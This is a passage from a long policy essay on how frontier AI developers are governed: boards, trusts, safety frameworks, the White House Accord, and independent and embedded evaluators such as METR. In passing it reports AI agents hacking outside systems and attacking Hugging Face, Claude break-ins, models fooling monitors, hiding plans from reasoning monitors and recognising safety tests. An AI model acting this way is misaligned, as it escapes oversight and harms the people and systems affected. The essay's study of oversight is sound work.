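At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses each model's risks and recommends safeguards. According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the chief executive, Sam Altman, or a designee then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. OpenAI's leaders can also decide without consulting the group. A safety committee of directors can reverse their decision, but only if it learns of the problem and is willing to act.

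Under Anthropic's May 2025 framework, a Responsible Scaling Officer's duties included approving training and release decisions. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the officer was supposed to make decisions or challenge them. This matters because someone who has approved a release is badly placed to question it afterwards. Eight of the twelve frameworks mentioned no comparable position.

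Internal audit was almost as rare. Internal auditors check other employees' work and ideally report to the board, so that the managers they criticize can't suppress their findings. Seven companies scored zero for it, including OpenAI and Meta. Microsoft did best with 50%, and Anthropic got 25%. Before the attack on Hugging Face, for example, an internal auditor at OpenAI might have told the people handling the outage about the agents' message board. Managers can still ignore an auditor's findings unless the board insists on a response.

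### Staff who object

Employees are often the first to know about a problem, but they usually have no formal power to stop it. On the day the White House Accord was signed in September 2026, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). If the report is right, more channels for complaints would not have been enough, because the executives had already heard the warnings.

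Anthropic and G42 each scored 90% for protecting people who speak up, the highest score. Anthropic's 2025 framework let staff report violations anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer and promised a way to take complaints about that officer to the board. Anthropic also promised not to use contracts that would discourage current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. OpenAI had shown the need for such a promise because, until Vox exposed the practice in May 2024, its departing employees risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company.

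Even without formal power, employees can threaten to leave, and a company in a close race can't easily replace them. This threat will weaken as AI models take over more of the research. It also does not always favor caution. In 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman as chief executive, then reinstated him after most employees threatened to leave.

### OpenAI's board and its replacement

On November 17, 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Almost all the company's employees threatened to quit, and investors pressed for his return. He was back within four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

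An independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about AI safety, had led to Altman's dismissal. The crisis therefore did not test whether a board could stop a dangerous model. The directors had the legal right to choose the chief executive, but Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and his colleagues, and the company would have been worth little without its staff. The same obstacle would exist in a dispute about safety.

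In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of the shares and can appoint and remove every director of the business. An agreement with California's attorney general gives the foundation's Safety and Security Committee explicit authority to halt a model's release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds.

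Most developers have not given any internal body this much power. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who wants development to pause, joined that board in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

However, many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." The foundation's 26% stake would be worth about $360 billion at the valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion that OpenAI was reportedly seeking in September 2026. A long halt could destroy much of that money, which the foundation could otherwise spend on good causes.

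### Anthropic's trust and its stock listing

Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust to give control over its board to people with no financial interest in the company. The trust has places for five trustees and had four in October 2026: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist.

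In 2023 the trust could elect one of Anthropic's five directors, with a plan to increase this to three, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). By 2026 it could elect four of seven. The trustees also receive advance notice of some important decisions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) points out that they have no say in daily management or strategy. To stop a dangerous project, they would have to work through the directors they choose.

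*Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by loops, a writer on the forum LessWrong, describes the board as it stood in early October. The trust held four of the seven seats, but one of them had been vacant since a resignation in May. That left three trust directors and three others, including the chief executive, Amodei, who could normally break a tie. Even voting together, the trust's directors could not have outvoted the other three.

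Anthropic listed its shares on the stock market in November 2026, which changed who elects the rest of the board.

| Who elects the directors | Before the listing | After the listing |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | 4 | 4 |
| Holders of common shares | 2 | None separately |
| Investors with preferred shares | 1 | None separately |
| All shareholders with a general vote | None | 3 |

The founders control that last group. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), its description of the offering for investors, sets out a single special share that carries 50.1% of the general vote and no right to profits. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds this share. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that issuing more stock cannot dilute it. If most of the founders cannot agree how to vote, the share's votes are divided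 in the same proportions as those of ordinary shareholders. The share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

Outside investors have very little power over Anthropic. They can't replace directors to force it to release a model early, and they can't replace the founders for being reckless. Amazon and Google each own more than 13% of the company, but their shares have no general vote.

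The trust kept its majority, but Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule it. Employees received a class of shares with votes only on limited matters. It is unclear whether this weakened the trust, because the earlier rules for overriding it were probably in a trust agreement that Anthropic had not published. If Mowshowitz is right, employees could decide a conflict between the founders and the trust. OpenAI's employees played a similar role in 2023, although they had no vote.

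The quality of the check also depends on the trustees, who choose their own successors. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." He had seen no explicit rule requiring the board to decide whether to release a dangerous model. Mowshowitz considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. It has appointed people who know how to run large organizations, but they would also need to understand a technical warning well enough to act on it against the founders' advice.

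In October, the safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board consisted of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust appears to have chosen both. But KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is using an exemption from stock exchange rules to put Daniela Amodei, its president, on the committee that oversees board nominations. That committee also gets advance notice when the trust appoints new trustees.

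Anthropic's financial commitments also limit its freedom to pause. In *Anthropic After the IPO*, Zinner (2026) counts roughly $900 billion in long-term commitments, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. About $71 billion of that falls due in the year after September 2026. Anthropic kept about $117 billion from the share sale, so it could afford a delay of a few months. A pause of several years would be much harder, even if the trustees wanted one.

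Like OpenAI's business, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose and the interests of people affected by its conduct. Under Delaware law, only shareholders, not members of the public, can sue to enforce this duty. They need at least 2% of the shares in a private company, but $2 million worth is enough in a listed one. Going public therefore made the duty easier to enforce in court, though a shareholder could also use the duty to argue that Anthropic was giving up too much profit. Courts mostly defer to directors who are well informed and have no conflict of interest.

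Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the shareholder votes at Meta and can replace directors who oppose him, so a safety committee there could restrain him only for as long as he allowed it.

### How promises change under pressure

When OpenAI revised its safety framework in April 2025, it said it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards." It promised to first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

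Anthropic's framework of May 2025 had a similar clause. Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer built dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards, reasoning that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small." Stelling and colleagues object that such clauses tie safety standards to what competitors do, so standards could decline across the industry.

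The companies' reasoning is strongest for misuse. If a terrorist can already get dangerous help from one company's model, a second company achieves less by refusing. The reasoning is much weaker for loss of control, because each company's model might escape separately. In the worked example with six developers and no outside checks, one careless company lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 0.735 to 0.387. If a second company then becomes equally careless, the chance falls to 0.204, a drop about half as large as the first but still substantial.

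Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, in the third version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Since 2023 it had promised not to train more capable models without adequate safeguards. The new version no longer committed Anthropic to this regardless of what its competitors did. It separated the steps Anthropic would take alone from those it thought the whole industry should take, and added regular public reports on risk. Anthropic still said it would delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

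Anthropic argued that a careful company that paused alone could make the world less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace." Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead." Chris Painter of METR took the change as evidence that society was not prepared for catastrophic risks from AI. He also worried that without firm thresholds, danger could grow gradually without setting off an alarm.

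Anthropic's argument against stopping alone may be correct. But a promise to stop is useful mainly when stopping would set the company back, and Anthropic withdrew its promise as competition intensified. Withdrawing it openly was better than keeping it on paper and quietly breaking it. Still, outsiders who relied on the 2023 promise when deciding how much regulation was necessary were relying on a commitment that lasted less than three years.

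xAI changed its framework with less explanation. Its draft had specific limits for dangerous capabilities, and the final version, published in August 2025, did not. Grok 4, which xAI had released the month before, exceeded the draft's limits on cyberattack skills.

A company can also leave a promise in place but remove the people who would carry it out. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) mentions that Meta disbanded its Responsible AI team, Microsoft eliminated its Ethics & Society division, and OpenAI repeatedly reorganized its safety teams. Some reorganizations may have been sensible, since a safety team can work better inside the group that builds the models, but the public usually has no way to judge which ones were.

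Companies can have good reason to weaken a safety rule. They wrote their first frameworks before they knew which tests would work, and some early commitments were probably mistakes. Stelling and colleagues found that companies often did not record what they had changed and why, so readers could not tell whether a company had learned something or was backsliding. A company could reduce this problem by announcing any weaker rule several months before it takes effect and letting its safety committee or trustees block it.

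A company can also do more than it promised. In October 2026 Mowshowitz took Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company would accept embedded evaluators but would not slow down on its own. A month later Anthropic delayed training its next model and adopted the 14-day waiting period. Outsiders could not have predicted this from its earlier commitments, and Anthropic is just as free to end the experiment as it was to start it.

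### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, six companies made a joint safety promise. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as President Trump, Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip company NVIDIA. No Chinese developer took part.

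Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
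4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord creates no new legal requirements and has no penalty for breaking its commitments. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Amodei described it as only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

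The four layers address real gaps. In the 2025 assessment, three of the six signatories scored zero on internal audit and none scored above 25%. Only OpenAI had a well-documented board committee for overseeing risk. If all six companies carried out the accord in good faith, most of them would be better supervised than one would have expected from their frameworks.

The accord gives the most freedom to the companies least likely to act in good faith. A developer can choose a friendly auditor or appoint loyal directors to the committee, and a controlling owner can replace any directors who prove less loyal. In terms of the worked example, the accord would raise the share of failures that careful companies catch, but might do little to raise that share at a careless one.

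### Two industries that regulated themselves

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a program of safety and environmental codes that every member had to adopt. For many years the association did not require outside inspections or expel members for poor performance.

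*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared pollution at members' and nonmembers' plants between 1987 and 1996 and found that members reduced theirs more slowly after the program began. It concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties, because a company can benefit from the program's reputation without doing what the program requires. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's air pollution, weighted by toxicity, by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the program. Pollution was falling across the industry, so this mostly means that members improved less. The association began requiring independent certification in 2005.

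The American nuclear industry did better. After the accident at the Three Mile Island power station in 1979, the companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined. INPO sends teams, including experienced staff from other companies, to inspect each plant about every two years. It grades the plant and shares the grade with the other companies' chief executives, but not with the public. The industry's insurer considers the grades when setting premiums.

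In the early 1980s, a typical American reactor shut down automatically about seven times a year because something had gone wrong. By 2010, the typical number was zero. INPO wasn't the only reason for the drop, since the government regulator also became stricter after Three Mile Island, and a reactor earns more money when it runs without interruption.

Joseph Rees argued in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that nuclear plant companies cooperated because an accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. He also showed that INPO needed the regulator's backing. For years INPO criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania without much effect. In 1987 the regulator closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then condemned its senior managers, and the company's top executives soon left.

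The accord is stronger than the early version of Responsible Care in that it includes outside auditors from the start, but it has nothing like INPO's grades or insurance premiums. The companies could add both without waiting for Congress if an association of developers graded each member's safety work and showed the results to every chief executive and insurer.

The regulator's role and the industry's cooperation would both be harder to copy. Most nuclear operators in the 1980s were local monopolies, so they lost no customers by telling one another how they had fixed a fault. AI companies compete for the same customers, and a method that makes a model safer may also make it more profitable. Like the nuclear operators, they have an interest in preventing an accident that would bring severe rules for everyone, but only to the extent that they expect a government to respond that way.

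## Independent auditors and embedded evaluators

An outside assessor can examine evidence that a company won't publish and tell everyone else what it means. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that the public needs such assessors because companies have good reasons to keep some details confidential, and because it often takes an expert to interpret them. In a frontier AI audit, as they define it, a third party uses deep access to non-public information to rigorously check a developer's claims about safety and security and to compare its practices with relevant standards.

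Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that outside evaluators have mostly tested models through an API, which lets them send requests to a model remotely. These tests can show what a model is able to do, but not how a company supervises the AI agents it runs internally, such as those that attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to work in developers' offices with nearly the same access as employees, as inspectors already do in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

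### From choosing the assessor to acting on the findings

Developers usually choose their own assessors and settle the terms in private contracts. A company can therefore pick a lenient assessor or replace a harsh one, and the public will hear only that independent experts took part. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms that would stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor. They also want a cooling-off period for anyone who moves between an auditor and a developer.

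An auditor paid by the developer it audits risks losing the next contract if it gives a bad report. The risk is greater than in ordinary accounting because there are so few frontier developers that one could supply much of an auditor's income. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial ties, and they consider it urgent to find other ways to pay auditors.

What assessors see depends partly on what they know to ask for. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes METR's requests in unusual detail. Anthropic had argued in its report that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning misaligned actions that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR sent the company a checklist of assumptions that the argument might depend on.

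One assumption concerned the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, which monitors read for warning signs. If training penalizes a model for writing down a bad plan, the model may learn to keep the plan without writing it down. Anthropic first replied that this pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised its report.

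METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen the checklist answers, to check whether those answers were true. Anthropic invited volunteers, but METR had interviewed only one by the time it published. That employee's account contained no substantial inconsistencies. METR could not directly verify some of Anthropic's technical estimates, such as the difference in effective computing power that had gone into two models.

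Charnock and colleagues propose letting evaluators see whatever the developer's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers can see, to reduce the chance that the evaluators miss something. The developer would also have to grant any further request or explain why it refused.

A thorough assessment can still miss problems if its scope is too narrow. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a lapse of about eleven months that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report. METR reviewed the parts of that report on misalignment and automated research, so even a perfect review would have missed the problem with the filters.

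Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators cover at least three areas: how the company monitors its internal AI agents, what stops those agents from exceeding their permissions, and whether its models are aligned. They think evaluation should be continuous, because an evaluator who visits once can't follow later changes or check whether a fix worked. Where this isn't yet possible, they suggest regular visits, with extra ones after serious incidents.

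Evaluators also need time and equipment. During the six-day investigation at OpenAI, the evaluators could not question the model involved or look directly at relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material to review that they had to delegate substantial parts of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

The developer may have the right to edit the assessor's report or stop its publication. Some editing is reasonable, because a description of a security hole could help an attacker. But a company could use the same right to remove an embarrassing finding. Charnock and colleagues would give developers only a narrowly defined right to redact sensitive information, and let evaluators say whether the missing parts matter to the conclusions. They want a detailed public report at least every three months.

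Finally, someone has to act on a bad finding. Charnock and colleagues want each developer to make a senior employee accountable for the response and to publish which recommendations it will adopt. Serious or unresolved problems would go to the board or a similar body, and to the government if that failed. The developer's executives and directors could still decide to release the model, because only a law can let an evaluator's finding block a release.

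### How much confidence an audit can provide

Two audits can reach the same conclusion but deserve very different amounts of trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make the difference clear.

| Level | What the auditor does | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company, and mainly assesses a particular system | The best existing practice, and the proposed minimum for frontier AI |
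| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements, and assesses the company as a whole | The proposed near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes still less for granted across the company's systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out that the company deceived the auditor about anything important | Not yet feasible |

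At the two feasible levels, the auditor must assume that the company isn't hiding something important. That is reasonable for a company that invited the auditor in and answers questions openly, but not for the least scrupulous developer, whose conduct matters most in a weakest-link problem. In the worked example, checks that stopped 80% of every developer's failures made the outcome much less dependent on one company. When the same checks stopped only 20% of the careless developer's failures, the outcome depended on that developer slightly more than with no checks. Audits that can't detect deception could produce a similar result.

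Nobody yet knows how to do an AAL-4 audit of an AI company. Brundage and colleagues want companies, governments and philanthropists to pay for research on the methods, and want the leading companies to test early versions.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports more often than any outsider has reviewed another developer's, so these reviews are the best evidence of what voluntary assessment can achieve.

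| Published | Subject | What METR could see | METR's view of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Full report, an internal review of it, written answers, interviews | Low |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Full report and other internal material | Very low but not negligible |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research | Report and some non-public material | Very low |
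| October 2026 | Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Internal version of the report only | Low |
| November 2026 | Automated research | Private version of the report and extensive other data | Low |

METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion every time. Its objections were to the reasons Anthropic gave.

An Anthropic report in October 2025 relied partly on the claim that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR mostly agreed but thought that a model might conceal a bad motive without any complex reasoning, because training could make concealment a habit. A model might also learn to recognize a safety test without writing anything about it. METR considered serious misalignment of this kind unlikely in Opus 4. METR's comments also improved the report, and between an earlier version of its review and the final one, the number of significant problems listed fell from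 six to three and the number of minor ones from 17 to nine.

In its March review, METR found several of Anthropic's supporting claims weak. It also pointed to minor misbehavior that Anthropic's alignment tests had missed, which suggested there might be more. METR said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Considering that record was sensible, but anyone deciding whether to release the model would not have had it.

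The May review was harsher. Anthropic had surveyed its own staff about whether the model could automate research, and METR (2026) thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had relied only on the report. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

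Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and the reviewers changed no conclusions while the company checked it. They agreed that the risk had been low in July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

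*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news article, reports that METR's reviewers also doubted that Anthropic's methods would reliably reveal a higher risk. Anthropic had tested how well its models could hide what they were doing, but the test left out some ways of fooling a monitor, such as persuading it that a harmful action was legitimate. Models had since used such methods in real incidents. Based on non-public examples in the report, METR thought that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. It recommended a full test of this monitoring by people trying to evade it.

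The public learned more from these reviews than it would have from Anthropic's conclusions alone, but the reviews are less reassuring as a permanent check. METR's agreement rested largely on the models' limited abilities, a reason that gets weaker with each new model. Anthropic raised its own rating of misalignment risk from "very low" in February to "low" in August. METR has also never had to tell Anthropic that an important model was too dangerous to use, so nobody knows how either would behave if METR did.

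Other developers have received less attention. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but xAI and Chinese developers did not take part. In October, METR also reported weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents.

### Embedded evaluators since September

The first embedded assessment took place in March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks trying to get around part of Anthropic's internal monitoring. The employee found several weaknesses the company had not known about. In September, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators continuing access without waiting for other companies to do the same. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised employee-like access too, and that Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella expressed general support.

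On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. The company linked this step to Amodei's promise and to the White House Accord's commitment to outside auditors.

According to 春夏冬's summary of the terms, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encouraged its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on alignment. Their access excludes material such as customer data, legally privileged documents and the internal design of Anthropic's models. Anthropic withholds the designs because the evaluators also work with its rivals and might accidentally leak something, but it can make an exception when the information matters to a risk assessment. The six must also not share what they learn with the rest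 of METR.

Anthropic divides evaluators into three tiers. It decides what evaluators in the lowest tier see and must approve what they publish. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can remove certain kinds of information. They may then say publicly whether they thought the removal was justified. METR is in the top tier, which has similar publishing rights and employee-like access. Anthropic still decides whether a passage falls into a category it may remove, but METR can tell the public what access it had.

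The arrangement has much in common with what Charnock and colleagues recommend. The main difference is over redaction. They want evaluators to keep editorial control, while Anthropic makes the final decision on what is confidential.

On November 5, METR published two assessments of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models had been low. It also thought those models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

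For the other assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, a broader right than it had described three weeks earlier. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk.

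That reason is hard to dismiss, since anyone who wants AI development to slow down should not want METR to publish a guide to faster research. But the redactions leave outsiders relying on METR's judgment where they would most like to check it. METR listed important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know roughly what is missing. They also know the evidence was ambiguous, because both METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to interpret it.

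Preparing for outside scrutiny can uncover problems before an evaluator finds anything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company was assembling material for METR when it found overlooked records containing Claude's fourth break-in.

Anthropic is also working with other assessors. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, is reviewing the part of the August report on chemical and biological weapons. For an earlier review, SecureBio received 110 pages of extra material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 follow-up questions over two months. The consulting firm Accenture will test models and safeguards, and Anthropic has had early talks with Hugging Face.

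Several embedded evaluators could notice different problems and make it harder for a company to rely on one friendly assessor, but they would do little to protect the public from a company that let none of them in.

### Whether evaluators can stay independent

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom governments place inside large banks. Karpf (2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*) thinks a better comparison is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron. Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding enormous debts. Andersen had approved its accounts, and Enron paid the firm more for consulting and other services than for the audit. Karpf argues that bank supervisors are effective because the law requires banks to admit them and the government can impose severe fines.

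Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. He predicts that an evaluator who does similar work at the next desk for a fifth of the money will eventually apply for one of those jobs, and may avoid offending Anthropic in the meantime. If the evaluator's salary matches what Anthropic pays, the money may come from people who have invested in Anthropic.

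The comparison with Andersen fits some evaluators better than others. 春夏冬 reports that Anthropic is discussing embedded trials that METR and other nonprofits would fund with their own money. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so losing Anthropic's cooperation would hurt it less than it would hurt a small firm that depends on audit fees. Accenture's position is closer to Andersen's, because Anthropic pays it directly for its work and the two companies are also business partners. Each expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years.

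Anthropic defines an independent evaluator as one that holds no shares in the company it assesses and does not depend on that company financially or operationally. Anthropic thinks funding for evaluators should eventually come from the government or from a fund with several contributors, but says neither source exists yet.

Social ties, like money, can bias an evaluator. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in the same research center as some of those employees. Gyges thinks that under the independence rules for accountants, METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic. He adds that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has over it.

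The objection about authority seems stronger than the one about bias. METR has told the public that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate and its monitoring weaker than it looked, which a captured auditor would have avoided. But METR needs Anthropic's permission to continue. A company that disliked its evaluator could end the arrangement, and the public might then learn less. An evaluator that foresees this might soften a report for the honorable reason of protecting its access.

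Outsiders have less need to trust evaluators who publish their evidence. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that other scientists should be able to read an evaluator's evidence and form their own view. This would expose evaluators who were incompetent or too friendly. Rival companies could also learn enough about which safety methods work to copy them.

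Cotra also thinks it is too early to concentrate on verifying what companies say about loss of control. Their claims are mostly too vague to confirm or disprove, and researchers have no settled way to test whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. She would rather have evaluators investigate open questions, as scientists do, and produce evidence that people could later use to write standards. Until such standards exist, even an honest, expert auditor may be unable to say whether a company has done enough.

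### Licensed private verifiers

Governments could leave the technical work to others and still supply some of the authority that voluntary evaluators lack. *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay republished by the Institute for Law and AI, describes a family of such proposals. Under these proposals, the state decides what level of safety it wants, then licenses private organizations that compete to certify that developers have reached it.

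The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has proposed "regulatory markets", in which developers would have to pay private regulators to oversee them, and the government would hold those regulators responsible for meeting its safety standards. The policy writer Dean Ball has argued for "private governance", which he compares to the supervision of banks. Supporters of both approaches doubt that legislators and government agencies understand frontier AI well enough to write good rules, or could revise them fast enough. They argue that private verifiers would be closer to the technology and that competition would push them to develop better methods.

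The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers. A California bill that would have protected certified developers from some lawsuits failed this year. Connecticut has passed a law creating a multiyear trial with up to five verifiers. Their approval would help a company in court but would not fully protect it.

AI Frontiers' essay objects that developers would typically choose and pay the verifiers under these plans, so verifiers could lower their standards to compete for developers' approval. The essay favors compulsory liability insurance because an insurer that underestimated the danger would lose its own money. Insurers would therefore have a reason to inspect carefully and charge careless developers more.

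Insurance would probably work best for accidents that an insurer could afford to cover. Once a disaster was large enough to bankrupt the insurer, any further damage would cost it nothing, so its premiums would not reflect the worst risks. If a catastrophe killed most of the people who might make a claim, the insurer might not pay at all.

Licensing can reduce the conflict of interest if the government revokes the licenses of verifiers that are too lenient, but somebody must check the verifiers' work to identify them. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" that could set standards for AI auditors and revoke their accreditation. It would be modeled on the board that Congress created after the Enron scandal to oversee accounting firms.

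### A trial of who should choose and pay

The best evidence on this question comes from pollution control. Gujarat, an industrial state in India, requires many factories to have their pollution audited every year. Each factory used to choose and pay its own auditor, who reported the results to the state regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested an alternative in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

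Researchers randomly divided 473 factories into two groups and followed them for two years. Factories in one group continued to choose and pay their auditors. For the other group, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. A second team repeated some of the auditors' measurements without warning them. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

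Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in their smoke, when the true figure was 59%. A suspicious number of their readings fell just below the limit. If every factory they reported was in fact over the limit, so were about 56% of the factories with clean reports, which means the regulator learned hardly anything from a clean report.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory was within the limit. Auditors who worked in both groups at the same time reported much more honestly when the factory had not chosen them, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people.

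Factories in the new system also reduced their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other group, and the worst polluters reduced theirs the most. This makes sense because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations, so those factories had the most to lose from a truthful report.

The trial supports having someone other than AI developers choose and pay their auditors. It can't show how much each change would help on its own, because the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeated measurements together. A plan that adopted only central payment might achieve much less.

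Money would not be a serious obstacle. Anthropic has roughly $71 billion in commitments falling due in the year after September 2026. A fund that collected one thousandth of that would raise about $71 million, which equals the commitments METR raised in six months, and other developers would contribute too. Random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat, which had many qualified auditors, because very few organizations can assess a frontier AI developer. If only three can do the work, a developer will soon know them all, and each auditor will know the secrets of several competing developers. A public body could still choose among them and rotate the teams.

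Checking the auditors would be even harder, because two people can't each measure the probability that a model is misaligned and compare their results with a legal limit, as they can with smoke from a chimney. But a second team could check narrower claims, for example by rerunning a test of dangerous capabilities. It could also plant faults in a monitoring system and see whether the auditor found them. An auditor who missed many planted faults would probably miss real ones too.

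AI evaluators may also be wrong for different reasons than the auditors in Gujarat, many of whom seem to have known that their figures were false. The difficulties METR describes have more to do with limited access, confidential evidence and unsettled science, and a new payment system would not solve them. The Gujarat trial will be most relevant when more developers have to hire auditors and commercial firms compete for the work.

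The fall in pollution is the result least likely to carry over to AI by itself. Gujarat's regulator could order a factory to close or have its electricity cut off, so factories had reason to fear an honest report. When an AI evaluator reports a serious danger today, the developer may face public criticism and questions from its board, but it can usually keep training.

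## Binding law and the governments that enforce it

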